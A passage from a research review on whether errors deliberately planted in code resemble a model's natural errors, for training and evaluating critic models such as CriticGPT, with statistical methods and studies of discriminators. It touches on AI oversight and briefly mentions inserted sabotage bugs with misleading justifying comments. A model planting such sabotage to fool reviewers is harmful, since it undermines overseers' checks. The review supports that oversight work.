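One way to control for differences between the texts is to compare a classifier given only the text with one also given measures of the model's reaction to it, such as how well the model predicted the text. For posts the model had trained on, the extra measures raised the AUC from 0.538 to 0.556, a significant improvement. For posts it had not trained on, the AUC went from 0.538 to 0.539. The method also gave the right answer for all 16 types of text in a larger collection, both when the model had trained on the text and when it had not.

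The same design would work for planted errors. One discriminator would receive only the confounds, and the other would receive the confounds and the error. If the second does no better on held-out items, there is no evidence that planted and natural errors differ beyond the confounds.

This approach can miss real differences. In nine of Zhao and colleagues' 16 comparisons with unseen text, the extra numbers lowered the AUC, presumably because a classifier with more inputs needs more examples. Large confounds are a bigger problem. When the comparison texts were GPT-4 paraphrases, which a classifier could recognise with an AUC of 0.99, the method failed to identify even the text that the model had trained on. If length and topic already separate two samples of errors almost perfectly, information about the errors themselves can barely improve the separation, so the researcher needs to collect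 better samples.

### Truncation and windows

Cutting all texts to the same length removes length as a clue. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, cut human texts to the length of the machine texts when they tested detectors of AI writing. Zhao and colleagues split each real passage in two and had a model continue the first part, so that the real and generated continuations followed the same opening. With passages of at most 64 tokens, a classifier's AUC was only 0.522. The length limit may partly explain this low score, since a short passage gives a classifier less evidence.

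With errors, the natural place to cut the text is at the end of the faulty step. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* cuts each solution just before the model's first mistake and generates planted errors from the same point, which matches both the host text and the position. Ending each text after the faulty step also limits it to one known error, but removes everything that follows. A model that goes wrong at step 3 usually builds on its wrong result, whereas an editor who changes step 3 may leave the later steps as they were. Those steps can then contradict the edited one, which a critic that reads the whole solution can detect but a discriminator that sees only the truncated text can't.

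A fixed window around the error keeps some of the text after it and removes most of the differences in length, but it requires an error with a definite location. *Watch Your Steps* (2024) had models write out their reasoning in labelled steps, which should make errors easy to locate, but 22% of the errors had no single step whose output was clearly wrong. The most common cause was copying a value from the wrong place. Excluding errors without a clear location would mainly remove natural errors, because an editor who plants a flaw by changing one line always knows where it is.

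### Conditional two-sample tests

Sorting texts into short and long is a crude control, since lengths still vary within each group. A conditional two-sample test handles confounds with many values. Its null hypothesis is that planted errors (P) and natural errors (Q) have the same distribution at every value c of the confounds:

P(error | c) = Q(error | c)

It does not matter how common each value of c is in either sample. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, describe two ways to carry out such a test. One of them generalises the weights of 1.75 and 0.5 from the length example. Each natural item gets the weight

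r(c) = P(c) / Q(c)

in both training and scoring. The researcher can estimate r by training a separate classifier to predict an item's origin from its confounds alone. If the samples are the same size, the weight is the odds of the predicted probability, as in Cai and colleagues' tests.

At a probability of 0.98 the weight is 49, so one unusual natural error could decide the result. Lee and colleagues simulated this problem with ten confounding measurements. With a sample size of 2,000, the weighted classifier test detected a real difference in 99% of trials when they cut off the extreme values of the confounds, but in only 9% when they did not. With a sample size of 200, even the version without extremes gave false alarms in 22% of trials instead of the intended 5%. Weighting also cannot help where one sample has no items. If every program over 500 lines has a natural error, the researcher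 has to leave those programs out.

The other approach tests whether an item's origin is independent of its error, given the confounds. Existing conditional independence tests can do this without estimating r, and most of them performed better under extreme confounds in the same simulation. *Nonparametric inference for ratios of densities* (2025) offers a permutation test that still uses weights, but its false-alarm rate exceeds the intended level only to the extent that the estimated weights are wrong.

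Lee and colleagues also prove that if a confound is continuous, any such test that keeps its false-alarm rate at 5% for every possible pair of distributions will detect any real difference at most 5% of the time. This is roughly because no two items have exactly the same value of the confound, so comparing them requires an assumption, such as that errors change gradually as texts get longer. Such an assumption seems reasonable for length but is harder to defend for topic or difficulty, which have no natural scale.

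### Why an embedding is a leaky control

Researchers could control for topic and difficulty by embedding each task and using the embedding as the confound c. But the embedding may capture the topic and not the difficulty. Natural errors come from harder tasks, and errors on hard tasks may also be subtler. A discriminator would then still associate subtle errors with the natural sample after the adjustment, even if planted and natural errors on the same task were alike.

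Thams and Lundborg (2026), in *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing*, measured this kind of leak in a case where they knew the right answer. They took 3,000 online posts and had a language model write a reader's comment on each one and, in a separate call, a summary of it. The two calls shared only the post, so the sentiments of the comment and the summary are independent given the post. Across posts, the two sentiments had a correlation of 0.516. Adjusting for the post should have reduced this to zero, but adjusting for an embedding of the post left 0.215 with one embedding model and 0.232 with another. Adjusting for the internal states of the model that wrote the texts worked no better. Thams and Lundborg point out that the regressions may have missed some of the information in the embeddings, but an ordinary user would face the same difficulty.

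When two quantities X and Y are truly independent given the text, the correlation that remains after adjusting for its embedding is

|λ| · √(R²_X · R²_Y)

R²_X is the share of the remaining variation in X that the full text would explain and the embedding does not, and R²_Y is the same share for Y. λ is the correlation between the parts of X and Y that the full text would explain and the embedding misses. For planted errors, X could be the origin of each item and Y the subtlety of its error. If the embedding misses only difficulty, and difficulty explains 10% of the remaining variation in both X and Y, the correlation between what remains of them is 0.1. With 800 items, an ordinary test at the 5% level would then falsely report a difference about 80% of the time.

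Thams and Lundborg propose choosing a tolerance beforehand and rejecting the null hypothesis only if the correlation exceeds it by more than chance would explain. In their example, a correlation of 0.12 with a standard error of 0.02 has a p-value below 0.00000001 in the ordinary test. Allowing for the embedding's predictions to have a mean squared error up to 10% higher than predictions from the full text gives a tolerance of 0.091 and raises the p-value to 0.07. An analyst cannot tell from the data whether a tolerance is large enough. In the experiment with generated comments, a tolerance that allowed for the worst case never gave a false alarm but detected only the strongest real effects, while half that tolerance gave false alarms almost as often as the ordinary test.

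When several items share the same text, controlling for that text does not require an embedding. Thams and Lundborg, for example, compared replies to the same comment in online debates. Comparing planted and natural errors on the same task likewise holds topic and difficulty fixed, which is a strong reason to accept losing the tasks that the model always fails.

### When a control removes a real difference

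Some of the differences in the list help make planted errors unrealistic. Suppose editors spread their errors evenly over a solution, while 75% of a model's errors fall in the second half. A discriminator that uses only position would have a balanced accuracy of 62.5%. If a researcher matches the errors on position, a discriminator may score 50%, and the researcher might conclude that the planted errors are a good substitute despite this difference.

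Planted errors can look just like natural ones at every position and still give a critic the wrong score if too many of them come early. Suppose a critic catches 80% of early errors and 40% of late ones. If half of the planted errors are early but only a quarter of the natural ones are, the critic will find 60% of the planted errors and 50% of the natural ones. A comparison matched on position will correctly show that planted and natural errors at the same position look alike, but it won't reveal the surplus of early errors. The editors should move some of the planted errors later.

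The cause of a length difference can help decide whether to control for it. If planted errors are in shorter programs because contractors wanted less work, length is unrelated to the errors themselves and the researcher should control for it. If natural failures are longer because a model that has gone wrong keeps trying to repair its answer, the extra length is a consequence of the error, and controlling for it hides a real difference that a critic will encounter in use. Often both causes are present, and it is then best to report the accuracy with and without the control, since the controlled result describes the errors and the uncontrolled result describes the collections that a critic would train on.

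### A four-cell design

Even when the samples match in task, length and position, only the planted texts have been edited. To measure the effect of editing, the researcher can add sham edits, which are changes made by the same procedure that leave the text correct. For example, if the planted error replaces `[[] for _ in range(n)]` with `[[]] * n`, a sham edit could replace the same code with `[list() for _ in range(n)]`, which still makes a new list each time.

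This gives four groups: untouched correct answers, correct answers with a sham edit, answers with a planted error, and answers with a natural error. A discriminator can compare any two of them.

| Comparison | What can separate the two groups |
|---|---|
| Untouched and sham edit | Traces of editing |
| Sham edit and planted error | Whether the edit made the text wrong |
| Untouched and planted error | Traces of editing and the planted error together |
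| Untouched and natural error | The natural error and anything else that goes with failing a task |
| Planted error and natural error | The kind of error, traces of editing and differences in host text |
| Sham edit and natural error | Nearly everything, so this comparison isolates nothing |

The first three comparisons can be free of confounds because the researcher assigns each correct answer at random to one of three groups, and the editors don't choose which texts to work on. Das and colleagues likewise recommend randomly split data over data matched afterwards. Researchers can't assign natural errors at random, so comparisons with them still need to use the same tasks and the other controls.

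Suppose a classifier separates planted from natural errors with 65% accuracy. If a second classifier can separate untouched from sham-edited texts, traces of editing may explain the first result. The researcher can check by running the second classifier on the planted and natural errors. Its training data contained no errors, so if it rates the planted texts as more likely to be edited, it is probably detecting the editing. If the second classifier cannot separate untouched from sham-edited texts at all, the difference between planted and natural errors more likely comes from the errors themselves or the host texts.

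Another option is to make sham edits to the natural failures too, so that every text in the main comparison has been edited. Shill and Nandi found 31 significant gains in detection after altering only the machine text, but none remained significant when they altered the human text in the same way. However, the edit and the error coincide in a planted text, while a sham edit to a natural failure will usually be in a different place from the error.

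Sham edits should resemble the edits that plant errors, changing about as many words in similar places, and someone has to confirm that they introduce no errors. Confirming this is easier for code, where tests can catch a mistake, than for a proof. Changing a number in a correct calculation nearly always makes it wrong, so a sham edit to a calculation has to reword a step instead, and rewording may leave different traces from changing a digit.

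## Experiments in which models or people tried to tell planted from real errors

The most direct way to test whether planted errors resemble natural ones is to mix the two and have a classifier or a person sort them. Very few published experiments do this with errors that a language model made without being asked to. Most instead compare planted errors with something easier to collect, such as correct code, bugs from a project's history or students' mistakes, and the meaning of a high or low score depends on which one they use.

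### How OpenAI's contractors planted bugs

An early attempt dates from 2024, when McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT. They took answers that ChatGPT had written in OpenAI's training pipeline, kept those in which at least half the lines were Python, and extracted the largest block of code from each. Contractors then planted bugs in this code. If an existing critic caught a bug in all three tries, the contractor was supposed to plant a trickier one.

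The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and themselves to find. They also updated the critic twice during the collection, so for much of the data contractors had to find bugs that ChatGPT missed, and for much of the rest they had to find bugs that an early CriticGPT missed.

The rule lets through many easy bugs. If a critic catches a bug with probability p on each of three independent attempts, the bug passes with probability 1 − p³. A bug that the critic catches 80% of the time therefore still passes 49% of the time. The pass rate is 88% when p is 50%, and 14% when p is 95%.

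### Two test sets selected in opposite ways

McAleese and colleagues tested critics on two sets of faulty code. Human Inserted Bugs contained planted errors held out from training, and Human Detected Bugs contained natural errors that raters had reported.

The inserted and detected bugs differ in difficulty and severity. Contractors who reviewed the code without help covered all the serious problems more often for detected bugs than for inserted ones. The inserted bugs were also more severe on average. The researchers say that the distribution of inserted bugs is quite different from that of natural errors.

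Selection alone could explain some of this difference, because a critic had to miss each inserted bug, while a person had to notice each detected bug. Suppose contractors and models each produce equal numbers of obvious and subtle bugs. If the critic catches obvious bugs 95% of the time and subtle ones 50% of the time, the rule of three attempts leaves a planted set that is 86% subtle. If raters notice obvious bugs three times as often as subtle ones, as in the earlier example, the natural set is 75% obvious. A discriminator that labels subtle bugs "planted" and obvious ones "natural" would then have a balanced accuracy of about 80%, even though the two sources had the same mix of bugs before selection.

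### The "tamper or not" discriminators

The discriminators in this project were language models that predicted whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. Each model read a program and gave a probability that it was "good". The training data included many other examples of good and bad code from various sources, and the researchers tuned the mix for the best accuracy on the tampering task.

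The models' training compute ranged from roughly a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's up to GPT-4's level. The researchers report that small models struggled and that accuracy rose smoothly with scale, but they show the balanced accuracies only in a graph.

The negative class was good code, so the accuracy doesn't show whether the discriminator can tell planted bugs from natural ones. If a contractor changes `[[] for _ in range(n)]` to `[[]] * n`, the discriminator can classify the edited program correctly by detecting the bug, without detecting any sign that a person planted it. It would classify a model's own `[[]] * n` the same way. The additional examples of bad code make this more likely, since bad code from other sources need not reflect the habits of OpenAI's contractors.

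High accuracy in this experiment is therefore ambiguous. Larger models are better at finding bugs, which could explain the whole rise in accuracy with scale, but they may also be better at spotting traces of editing. Comparing planted errors with sham edits, as in the four-cell design, would help separate the two.

Low accuracy is more informative, because a discriminator could have succeeded by detecting either the bug or a trace of editing, and a small model that fails has detected neither reliably. If contractors had left a crude giveaway in most programs, such as a stock comment, even a small model should have learned it. The researchers ran the experiment partly for this reason, and the result supports their conclusion that no trivial method detects the inserted bugs. The result doesn't rule out giveaways that only a larger model could learn.

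The discriminators may also have used length to tell the answers apart. In the critics' training data, tampered answers averaged 396 tokens and unmodified ones 313. If the lengths followed bell curves that fit these averages and the longest 5% of each group, a cut-off on length would be right about 61% of the time. The tampered and unmodified answers evidently came from somewhat different tasks, since inserting a bug is unlikely to add 80 tokens to an answer. The questions also differed in length, which a bug can't affect, averaging 110 tokens for tampered answers and 92 for unmodified ones. The discriminators' data may have been better balanced than the critics' training data.

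McAleese and colleagues hoped the discriminators would reveal what a model can detect about a bug but leaves out of its critique. In the tenth of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. Critics could therefore often find bugs without the cues the discriminator relied on. This is weak evidence against the worry that critics succeed only by recognising signs of tampering, because the discriminator may have been poor at detecting both bugs and tampering.

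### How the critics did on each set

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but only 63% of the time on detected bugs. Testing only on inserted bugs would therefore have made CriticGPT look much better relative to human reviewers.

The human reviewers also did better on detected bugs, so the drop doesn't prove that CriticGPT had learned something specific to planted bugs. A comparison with ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, avoids this problem. CriticGPT also won that comparison on detected bugs, with 63% of preferences.

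A version of CriticGPT that used only reinforcement learning (training by reward), without an additional search over possible critiques, did better relative to ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on detected ones. McAleese and colleagues say it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On detected bugs, its critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. The researchers attribute this partly to a more cautious critic, which makes fewer false claims but also misses more problems, and partly to ChatGPT's greater compute. CriticGPT did better on both sets of bugs than a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar scale.

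Critics trained without planted errors, only on comparisons of critiques for unmodified code, did badly on both inserted and detected bugs in an automated evaluation by GPT-4. The researchers suspect that people disagreed too much about critiques when they had no known bug to refer to. Training on planted errors thus improved the critic on natural ones even though the two distributions differed, but the mismatch in error types seems to have narrowed what the critic reported.

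### Two model judges and 700 pairs of patches

A much more recent experiment compares planted errors with real bugs rather than with good code. In *WitnessGym*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent to insert bugs into six Java projects and kept a bug only if one of the project's existing tests exposed it. They then changed the code's structure, for example by adding helper functions, while preserving the bug. To check realism, they matched 700 of the resulting cases with 700 historical bugs by project and edit size.

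Two language models, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted as judges. They saw each bug as a patch, a list of the lines that turn working code into faulty code. In the main task, a judge saw a planted and a historical patch side by side and chose the more realistic one. Each pair appeared twice, with the positions swapped.

| | GPT-5.6-Terra or Claude Sonnet 4.6, lower score | Higher score |
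|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 51.64% | 52.14% |
| Pairs in which the planted patch had conspicuous artefacts | 84.50% | 92.00% |

Qi and colleagues required the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between 45% and 55%, and both judges met this condition. They computed the intervals by resampling related judgements together, so repeated verdicts on the same pair did not count as independent evidence. The pairs were matched on project and edit length, so the judges could not use either as a clue. Few realism checks in this field have both an equivalence margin and positive controls.

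The conclusion still applies only to these judges. The artefacts in the control pairs were conspicuous, and a judge that detects them may miss subtler signs. A preference for one position can also pull a score towards chance. A judge that always chose the patch on the left would score exactly 50% over the two orders, however different the patches were. Qi and colleagues report some position preferences, but the control results show that the judges could still detect an obvious difference.

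A more important limitation is that the judges received instructions but no training on labelled patches. They could apply their general idea of a realistic bug, but they could not learn what was typical of this collection. The benchmark's most common planted bug, an inverted or weakened guard condition that lets the wrong inputs through, may look ordinary in any single patch. But it accounts for 688 of the 1,300 cases, because the researchers used it to study other variables.

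Suppose the 700 sampled cases kept this proportion, and inverted guards made up 10% of the historical bugs. A trained discriminator could label every inverted guard "planted" and everything else "historical". It would correctly label about 53% of the planted bugs and 90% of the historical ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 71%. The sample may have had a more even mix, and the true share of inverted guards among historical bugs may be different. Still, the example shows how a collection can be easy for a trained classifier and difficult for a prompted judge.

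The historical bugs are also human mistakes, so even if a trained discriminator did no better than chance at telling them from the planted bugs, that would not show that the planted bugs resemble those a language model makes.

### Experts who may have compared two synthetic collections

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether models repair only the faulty lines of a program, includes a similar check with people. Programmers with more than five years of Python experience saw 200 faulty programs, each with the task it was meant to solve. Half came from the benchmark, where language models had inserted the bugs. The other half came from an older collection, DebugBench, and were matched by number of bugs and type of problem. The programmers judged whether each bug was natural or inserted by a model.

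The experts were right 55.0% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.1% to 61.7%. The paper finds no evidence that experts can reliably tell planted errors from real ones. This is a fair reading of the statistics, but the interval also includes 60% accuracy, which would imply a total variation distance of at least 0.2.

A bigger problem is that the experiment labels the DebugBench programs as natural, although the same appendix describes DebugBench as a "human-validated synthetic debugging benchmark". If its bugs are synthetic, the experts were comparing two collections of planted bugs, and the correct answer for all 200 programs was "inserted". Near-chance accuracy would then show only that the two methods of planting produce similar bugs.

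### SWE-Synth: 377 judgements by 11 programmers

In *SWE-Synth*, Pham, Phan and colleagues (2025) asked 11 people with Python experience to label bugs as real or synthetic. The survey drew on 200 real bugs from GitHub and 200 synthetic ones from the researchers' own collection. For each bug, participants saw the faulty code, a correction, the error log and a short description written by a language model. They gave 377 answers, about 34 each.

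| | Answered "synthetic" | Answered "real" |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic bugs | 83 | 101 |
| Real bugs | 68 | 125 |

In total, 208 answers were correct, or 55.17%. Pham and colleagues call this only slightly above random guessing. It is a small excess, but it is nominally significant. If every answer were a coin toss, the standard deviation of the accuracy would be 1/(2√377), or about 2.6 points, so

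z = (0.5517 − 0.5) / 0.0258 ≈ 2.0

The one-sided p-value is about 0.025. By the usual 5% standard, the participants did better than chance.

This calculation treats the answers as independent, which exaggerates how much 11 people can show about programmers in general. Someone who knows the projects well, for example, may do better on most of their 34 bugs. Even a correlation of 0.02 in correctness between one person's answers would make the 377 answers worth about 226 independent ones and lower the z value to about 1.6. The study gives weak evidence of a small difference, but the study is far too small to show that programmers in general would do no better than chance.

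Participants also favoured the answer "real", giving it 60% of the time. They called 65% of real bugs and 55% of synthetic bugs real. This 10-point gap is the useful measure of whether they could tell the bugs apart, and it corresponds to a total variation distance of at least 0.1, apart from sampling error. Pham and colleagues take the fact that more synthetic bugs passed as real than the reverse as a sign that the synthetic bugs were difficult to recognise. However, a participant who guessed "real" 60% of the time would produce the same imbalance without any ability to tell the bugs apart.

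The researchers made the synthetic bugs in this study by removing the body of a function or class and having a language model rewrite it from the surrounding code and documentation. They kept the new version if it failed at least one test. Because the model's task was to write correct code, its errors are semi-natural rather than planted in the usual sense. The real bugs were human mistakes, so the survey tested whether a model's errors look like people's errors. To the extent that they do, historical bugs are a reasonable substitute for natural model errors, at least for a person reading a snippet of code.

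### What a deception rate leaves out

Some studies report only how often people mistake planted errors for real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models write faulty programs like those that students submit in an introductory course. They tested five models for structural similarity to student code. For the human evaluation, they used Claude Sonnet 4 with a prompting method in which the model criticises and revises its own output. This was one of the two combinations of model and prompting method that came closest to student code.

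Two annotators split 205 student programs and 196 generated ones between them and judged each without knowing its source. They labeled 164 of the 196 generated programs as human-written, a deception rate of 83.7%. Keramati and colleagues conclude that the generated errors are functionally indistinguishable from students' errors.

That conclusion requires a number that the study does not report: how many of the 205 student programs the annotators judged to be human. Write d for the deception rate and h for the share of student programs judged human. The balanced accuracy is

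(h + 1 − d) / 2

With d fixed at 83.7%, the result depends entirely on h:

| Student programs judged human | Balanced accuracy | Minimum total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 58% | 0.16 |
| 84% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 43% | 0.14 |
| 60% | 38% | 0.24 |

The annotators could have recognised every student program, or they could have called nearly everything human. The judge of synthetic course reviews had a deception rate of 100% because it called nearly everything real (56 of 60 reviews). The table also includes accuracies below 50%. These would also reveal a difference, since the generated programs would have seemed more human than the students' own.

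Keramati and colleagues had annotators rate how plausible each error was as a beginner's mistake, from 1 to 5. Generated programs averaged 4.27 and student programs 3.78, a significant difference. The researchers explain that the generated programs usually contained one clean, recognisable mistake, like a textbook example. The prompts had asked for exactly one logical error per program, whereas students often made several mistakes at once or chose the wrong approach altogether.

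The annotators' classification of the errors shows how large the difference was:

| Type of error | Student programs | Generated programs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty condition | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Boundary, such as a loop that stops one step early | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Misunderstood concept or task | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Misused method | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Variable scope | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Data type | 3.9% | 0.5% |
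| Infinite loop | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Other, including several faults at once | 28.3% | 7.1% |

A simple rule based on this table would label a program as generated if its error is a faulty condition, a boundary mistake or a misunderstanding, and as human otherwise. It would correctly label about 85% of the generated programs and 48% of the student ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 67%. It would do slightly worse on new programs, since the rule was based on the same data. Even so, error type alone separates the collections fairly well, despite a deception rate of 84%.

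The two results are compatible because the annotators judged one program at a time. A single program with a faulty condition is believable as student work, and only the whole collection shows that faulty conditions are nearly twice as common as they should be.

Deception rates from different studies are also hard to compare. The equivalent figure in Pham and colleagues' survey is 55%, well below 84%, but their participants were more reluctant to call anything real and accepted only 65% of the genuine bugs. Without the acceptance rate for genuine errors in the student programs, nobody can say which study's errors were harder to recognise.

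Ratings of realism have the same limitation. *BuggyMLE* (2026) inserts bugs into machine-learning projects and grades their realism from 1, for overt sabotage with a made-up justification in a comment, to 5, for bugs that resemble honest mistakes, such as returning the order in which items would be sorted instead of their ranks. The scale can help a developer discard crude bugs, but interpreting an average of 4 requires knowing how natural errors score. The Java study suggests that they might score below 4.

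### What trained classifiers, prompted models and people can each detect

None of these experiments trained a discriminator on planted errors against a model's natural ones.

| Experiment | Synthetic items | Comparison items | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues | Bugs inserted by contractors | Good code | Trained models |
| Qi and colleagues | Bugs inserted by a coding agent | Bugs from project histories | Prompted models |
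| *Precise Debugging Benchmark* | Bugs inserted by models | Bugs from a collection it also calls synthetic | Expert programmers |
| Pham and colleagues | A model's failed attempts to rewrite code | Bugs reported on GitHub | Programmers |
| Keramati and colleagues | Faulty programs written by a model on request | Students' faulty programs | Two annotators |

The type of judge matters because a trained classifier can learn facts about a whole collection that nobody could infer from one item. For example, it can learn that half of the planted bugs are inverted guards, or that contractors put spaces around multiplication signs, even if the researcher never suspected these patterns. But training it requires many labelled examples, including natural errors, which are scarcer than planted ones.

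A prompted model needs no training examples, so it can be useful when a researcher has only 50 natural errors. It classifies each item using the associations it already has with planted and natural errors. If those associations are wrong, giving it more items will not correct them. Running the model several times on each item reduces the randomness in its answers but does not increase the number of errors in the sample.

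People have the same difficulty if they never find out which of their answers were right. But they can notice that an error makes no sense in context and explain why. A programmer who sees an elaborate comment defending an obviously wrong line may conclude, without having seen another example, that somebody planted the line. Researchers can then check the rest of the collection for the specific features that such explanations mention.

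People are also slow. CriticGPT's contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to review one answer, and at that rate 200 answers would take nearly 170 hours. Deciding whether a bug looks planted can be much quicker when the survey marks it, but a person who hasn't found the bug can judge only the text around it.

A researcher could make the human test more sensitive by treating people as classifiers. Participants would study labelled examples of planted and natural errors, then sort new ones. All programs from the same host text would go in either the study set or the test set. This would test whether people can learn the difference, rather than whether they already expect it, as an ordinary survey does.

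The most relevant judge depends on who will use the planted errors. A test of human code reviewers needs errors that people can't recognise as planted. A critic model trained on planted errors is more like a trained classifier. McAleese and colleagues' token counts imply that CriticGPT's training data contained about 7,300 tampered answers, and training rewarded the model for catching the bugs in them. With thousands of examples, a model could easily learn a giveaway that no person would notice among 34 bugs.

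When judges disagree, the highest reliable accuracy gives the strongest lower bound on how different the collections are, even if another judge scores near chance. For example, if a trained classifier could separate Qi and colleagues' patches with 70% accuracy, the total variation distance between the two sets of patches would be at least 0.4. The two prompted judges' scores of 52% would still measure how well those judges could tell the patches apart.

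OpenAI had most of the material for the missing experiment in 2024, since its inserted and detected bugs were both in Python code from ChatGPT. A fair comparison would have required selecting both kinds of bug the same way, for instance by keeping only those that a new group of raters noticed and that the same critic missed at least once. Other researchers can't run this comparison on the original data because OpenAI did not release it.

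## Finding what gives planted errors away

High accuracy on a fair test shows that planted and natural errors differ, but a developer who wants to make better planted errors also has to know how they differ. Methods for finding out range from reading a few dozen texts to comparing the internal features of a language model. They all look for features that predict whether an error is planted, but a predictive feature may not cause the difference. For example, if contractors prefer to edit game programs, the word "board" will predict planting, but deleting it would leave the two collections about as different as before.

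### Reading the most confident verdicts

The simplest method is to sort the held-out items by score and read both ends of the list. Lopez-Paz and Oquab did this with images. The images their classifier labeled fake with high confidence looked worse than those it labeled real with low confidence.

A researcher might read the 20 items with the highest scores and the 20 with the lowest, and write down anything that recurs. They would then count how often it occurs in random samples of the planted and the natural errors, because an odd comment that appears in eight of the top 20 may be just as common among natural errors.

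Reading the top 20 examples works well if a fifth of the planted errors contain a distinctive phrase, but it would probably not reveal that the planted lines are all slightly longer. A feature that recurs in the top 20 may also come from the host texts, for instance if one contractor edited most of them.

### Inspecting a simple model

A researcher can also measure a few dozen features of each text, such as its length, number of comments and type of error, and train a logistic regression on them. If the features are on the same scale, the largest weights show which features affect its predictions most. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab examined the weights of a small neural network, they found that it distinguished positive from negative facial expressions mainly by the eyebrows, smile lines and lips.

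The weights of a logistic regression are unreliable when features are correlated. If planted programs are shorter and also have fewer comments, the regression may put nearly all the weight on length in one sample and on comments in another, with the same accuracy. It also can't detect a comment that contradicts its code unless one of the features records the contradiction.

Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, used a discriminator that learns short if-then rules. They wanted to know whether testing a driving system on synthetic images reveals the same failures as testing it on real ones. The system labels each pixel of a street scene as road, car, person or another class. The researchers used an image generator to make a synthetic version of each real image from its label map, so that both had the same layout. They ran the system on both and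 described each segment of its output with 35 numbers, including the segment's size and the system's uncertainty at the segment's edges.

The discriminator had to tell from these numbers whether the input image was real. Its accuracy was fairly high, and on average it was higher when the researchers kept only the errors, meaning segments with no correct overlap. Comparing all of a model's outputs may therefore understate how much its errors differ. The best rules used only one number at a time. On one of the two sets of images, the rules for the full output mostly concerned the edges of segments. The researchers suggest this may be because the image generator struggles with pixels at the boundaries between objects. This diagnosis is useful because it identifies something to improve. In the other comparisons, the rules were too scattered to interpret easily.

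The accuracies should be read with some caution because the real and synthetic groups differed in size and Rosenzweig and colleagues reported plain accuracy. All the errors were the system's own, so the study is closer to a comparison of semi-natural and natural errors than to a test of planted ones. It does show that distinguishability need not track performance, since the discriminator's accuracy for a class of object did not follow the gap in the system's performance between real and synthetic images. For cars and people, the system's scores on the paired images had a correlation of about 0.7, even though its errors on the two kinds of image were easy to tell apart.

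### Masking and swapping

To test whether comments give planted errors away, a researcher can replace every comment with a blank marker and measure how far the trained discriminator's accuracy falls. The fall shows how much the discriminator relied on comments, although some of it may occur only because the discriminator has never seen text with gaps. Swapping comments between programs avoids the gaps but creates mismatches between comments and code. Training a new discriminator on the masked programs avoids both problems and shows how much information about the errors' origin remains without the comments.

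Masking can miss a giveaway that occurs in several places. *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (Rafi, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 98.9% accuracy in separating real from generated faces using only one part of the face, such as an eye, an eyebrow or an ear. Hiding the eyes would therefore hardly affect a classifier that sees the whole face, even though the eyes alone are enough to identify a fake. A researcher should test the classifier on each part alone as well as with that part hidden.

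It also helps to test on items that lack a suspected cue. Eslamloo and Roy (2026) did this in *RXSynth* with models trained to tell faulty Java methods from repaired ones. The models were less accurate than a rule based on length, and their accuracy fell to about chance where the repair added no tokens.

### Asking a language model for differences

A researcher can have a language model propose which features to measure instead of guessing them. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) first trains a classifier to separate two collections of texts, then keeps the texts it classifies most confidently, because random ones may be too alike to reveal anything. GPT-3 reads five of these from each collection and completes a sentence about how they differ. This produces 60 hypotheses, and a second model checks each one on a larger sample.

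*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) increases the number of texts to 25 from each collection. It also adds a step that rewrites GPT-3's proposed statements, because they often described a whole collection, while the checking model reads one text at a time. For example, "Planted programs have more misleading comments" would have to become "has a comment that contradicts the code", which is either true or false of each program.

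The check should use errors that played no part in training the classifier or proposing the hypotheses. If 40% of planted errors and 15% of natural ones have a property, the total variation distance (TV) between the collections is at least 0.25, apart from sampling error. Testing 60 hypotheses at the 5% level would produce about three false discoveries if the collections were the same. Dividing the significance level by 60 prevents this but reduces power. With 100 errors of each kind and a property that about 30% of them have, the observed gap would have to be about 20 percentage points, instead of 11, to be significant.

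This method can't find a difference that the model doesn't detect or describe, such as a small shift in line length. The classifier also determines which texts the model is given, so the method may miss any difference that the classifier misses. A hypothesis such as "creates a game board" can pass the check simply because of which programs the contractors chose.

### Comparing sparse-autoencoder features

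A language model represents each token by a vector h, whose individual numbers seldom have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites h as a much longer vector z in which nearly all the entries are zero. *LatentDiff* (2026), which applies the method to images, describes the usual form, which in simplified notation is

z = σ(A(h − b)) and ĥ = Dz + b

Training adjusts A, D and b to make the reconstruction ĥ close to h. The function σ usually keeps only the largest entries. Each entry of z is called a feature, and many features respond to something a person can recognise.

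*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calculates the share of texts in each collection in which a feature is active on at least one token. A language model then turns the largest differences into hypotheses, with a warning in its prompt that some features are inaccurate. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares the outputs of two models in much the same way. In that paper, a language model relabels each candidate feature using texts that do and don't activate it, then summarises the features as hypotheses.

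Counting the texts in each collection that contain a feature can reveal a pattern that nobody thought to look for, but the count depends on text length. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 200 in both collections. It will occur at least once in 78% of texts with 300 tokens and 87% of texts with 400, so the difference in length alone produces a gap of 9 points. A contradiction between two distant lines may also have no feature of its own. Simple language-model methods are competitive, according to the 2026 paper's title, so it makes sense to try them first.

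### Testing at several levels of abstraction

A more systematic approach is to remove detail in stages and train a new discriminator at each stage. Rafi, Rosa and colleagues did this with 70,000 photographs of faces and 70,000 generated faces from each of three image generators. If the generated faces differed from the photographs only in fine texture, the discriminator's accuracy should have fallen to 50% once the texture was gone.

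| What the classifiers received | Best accuracy for each of the three generators |
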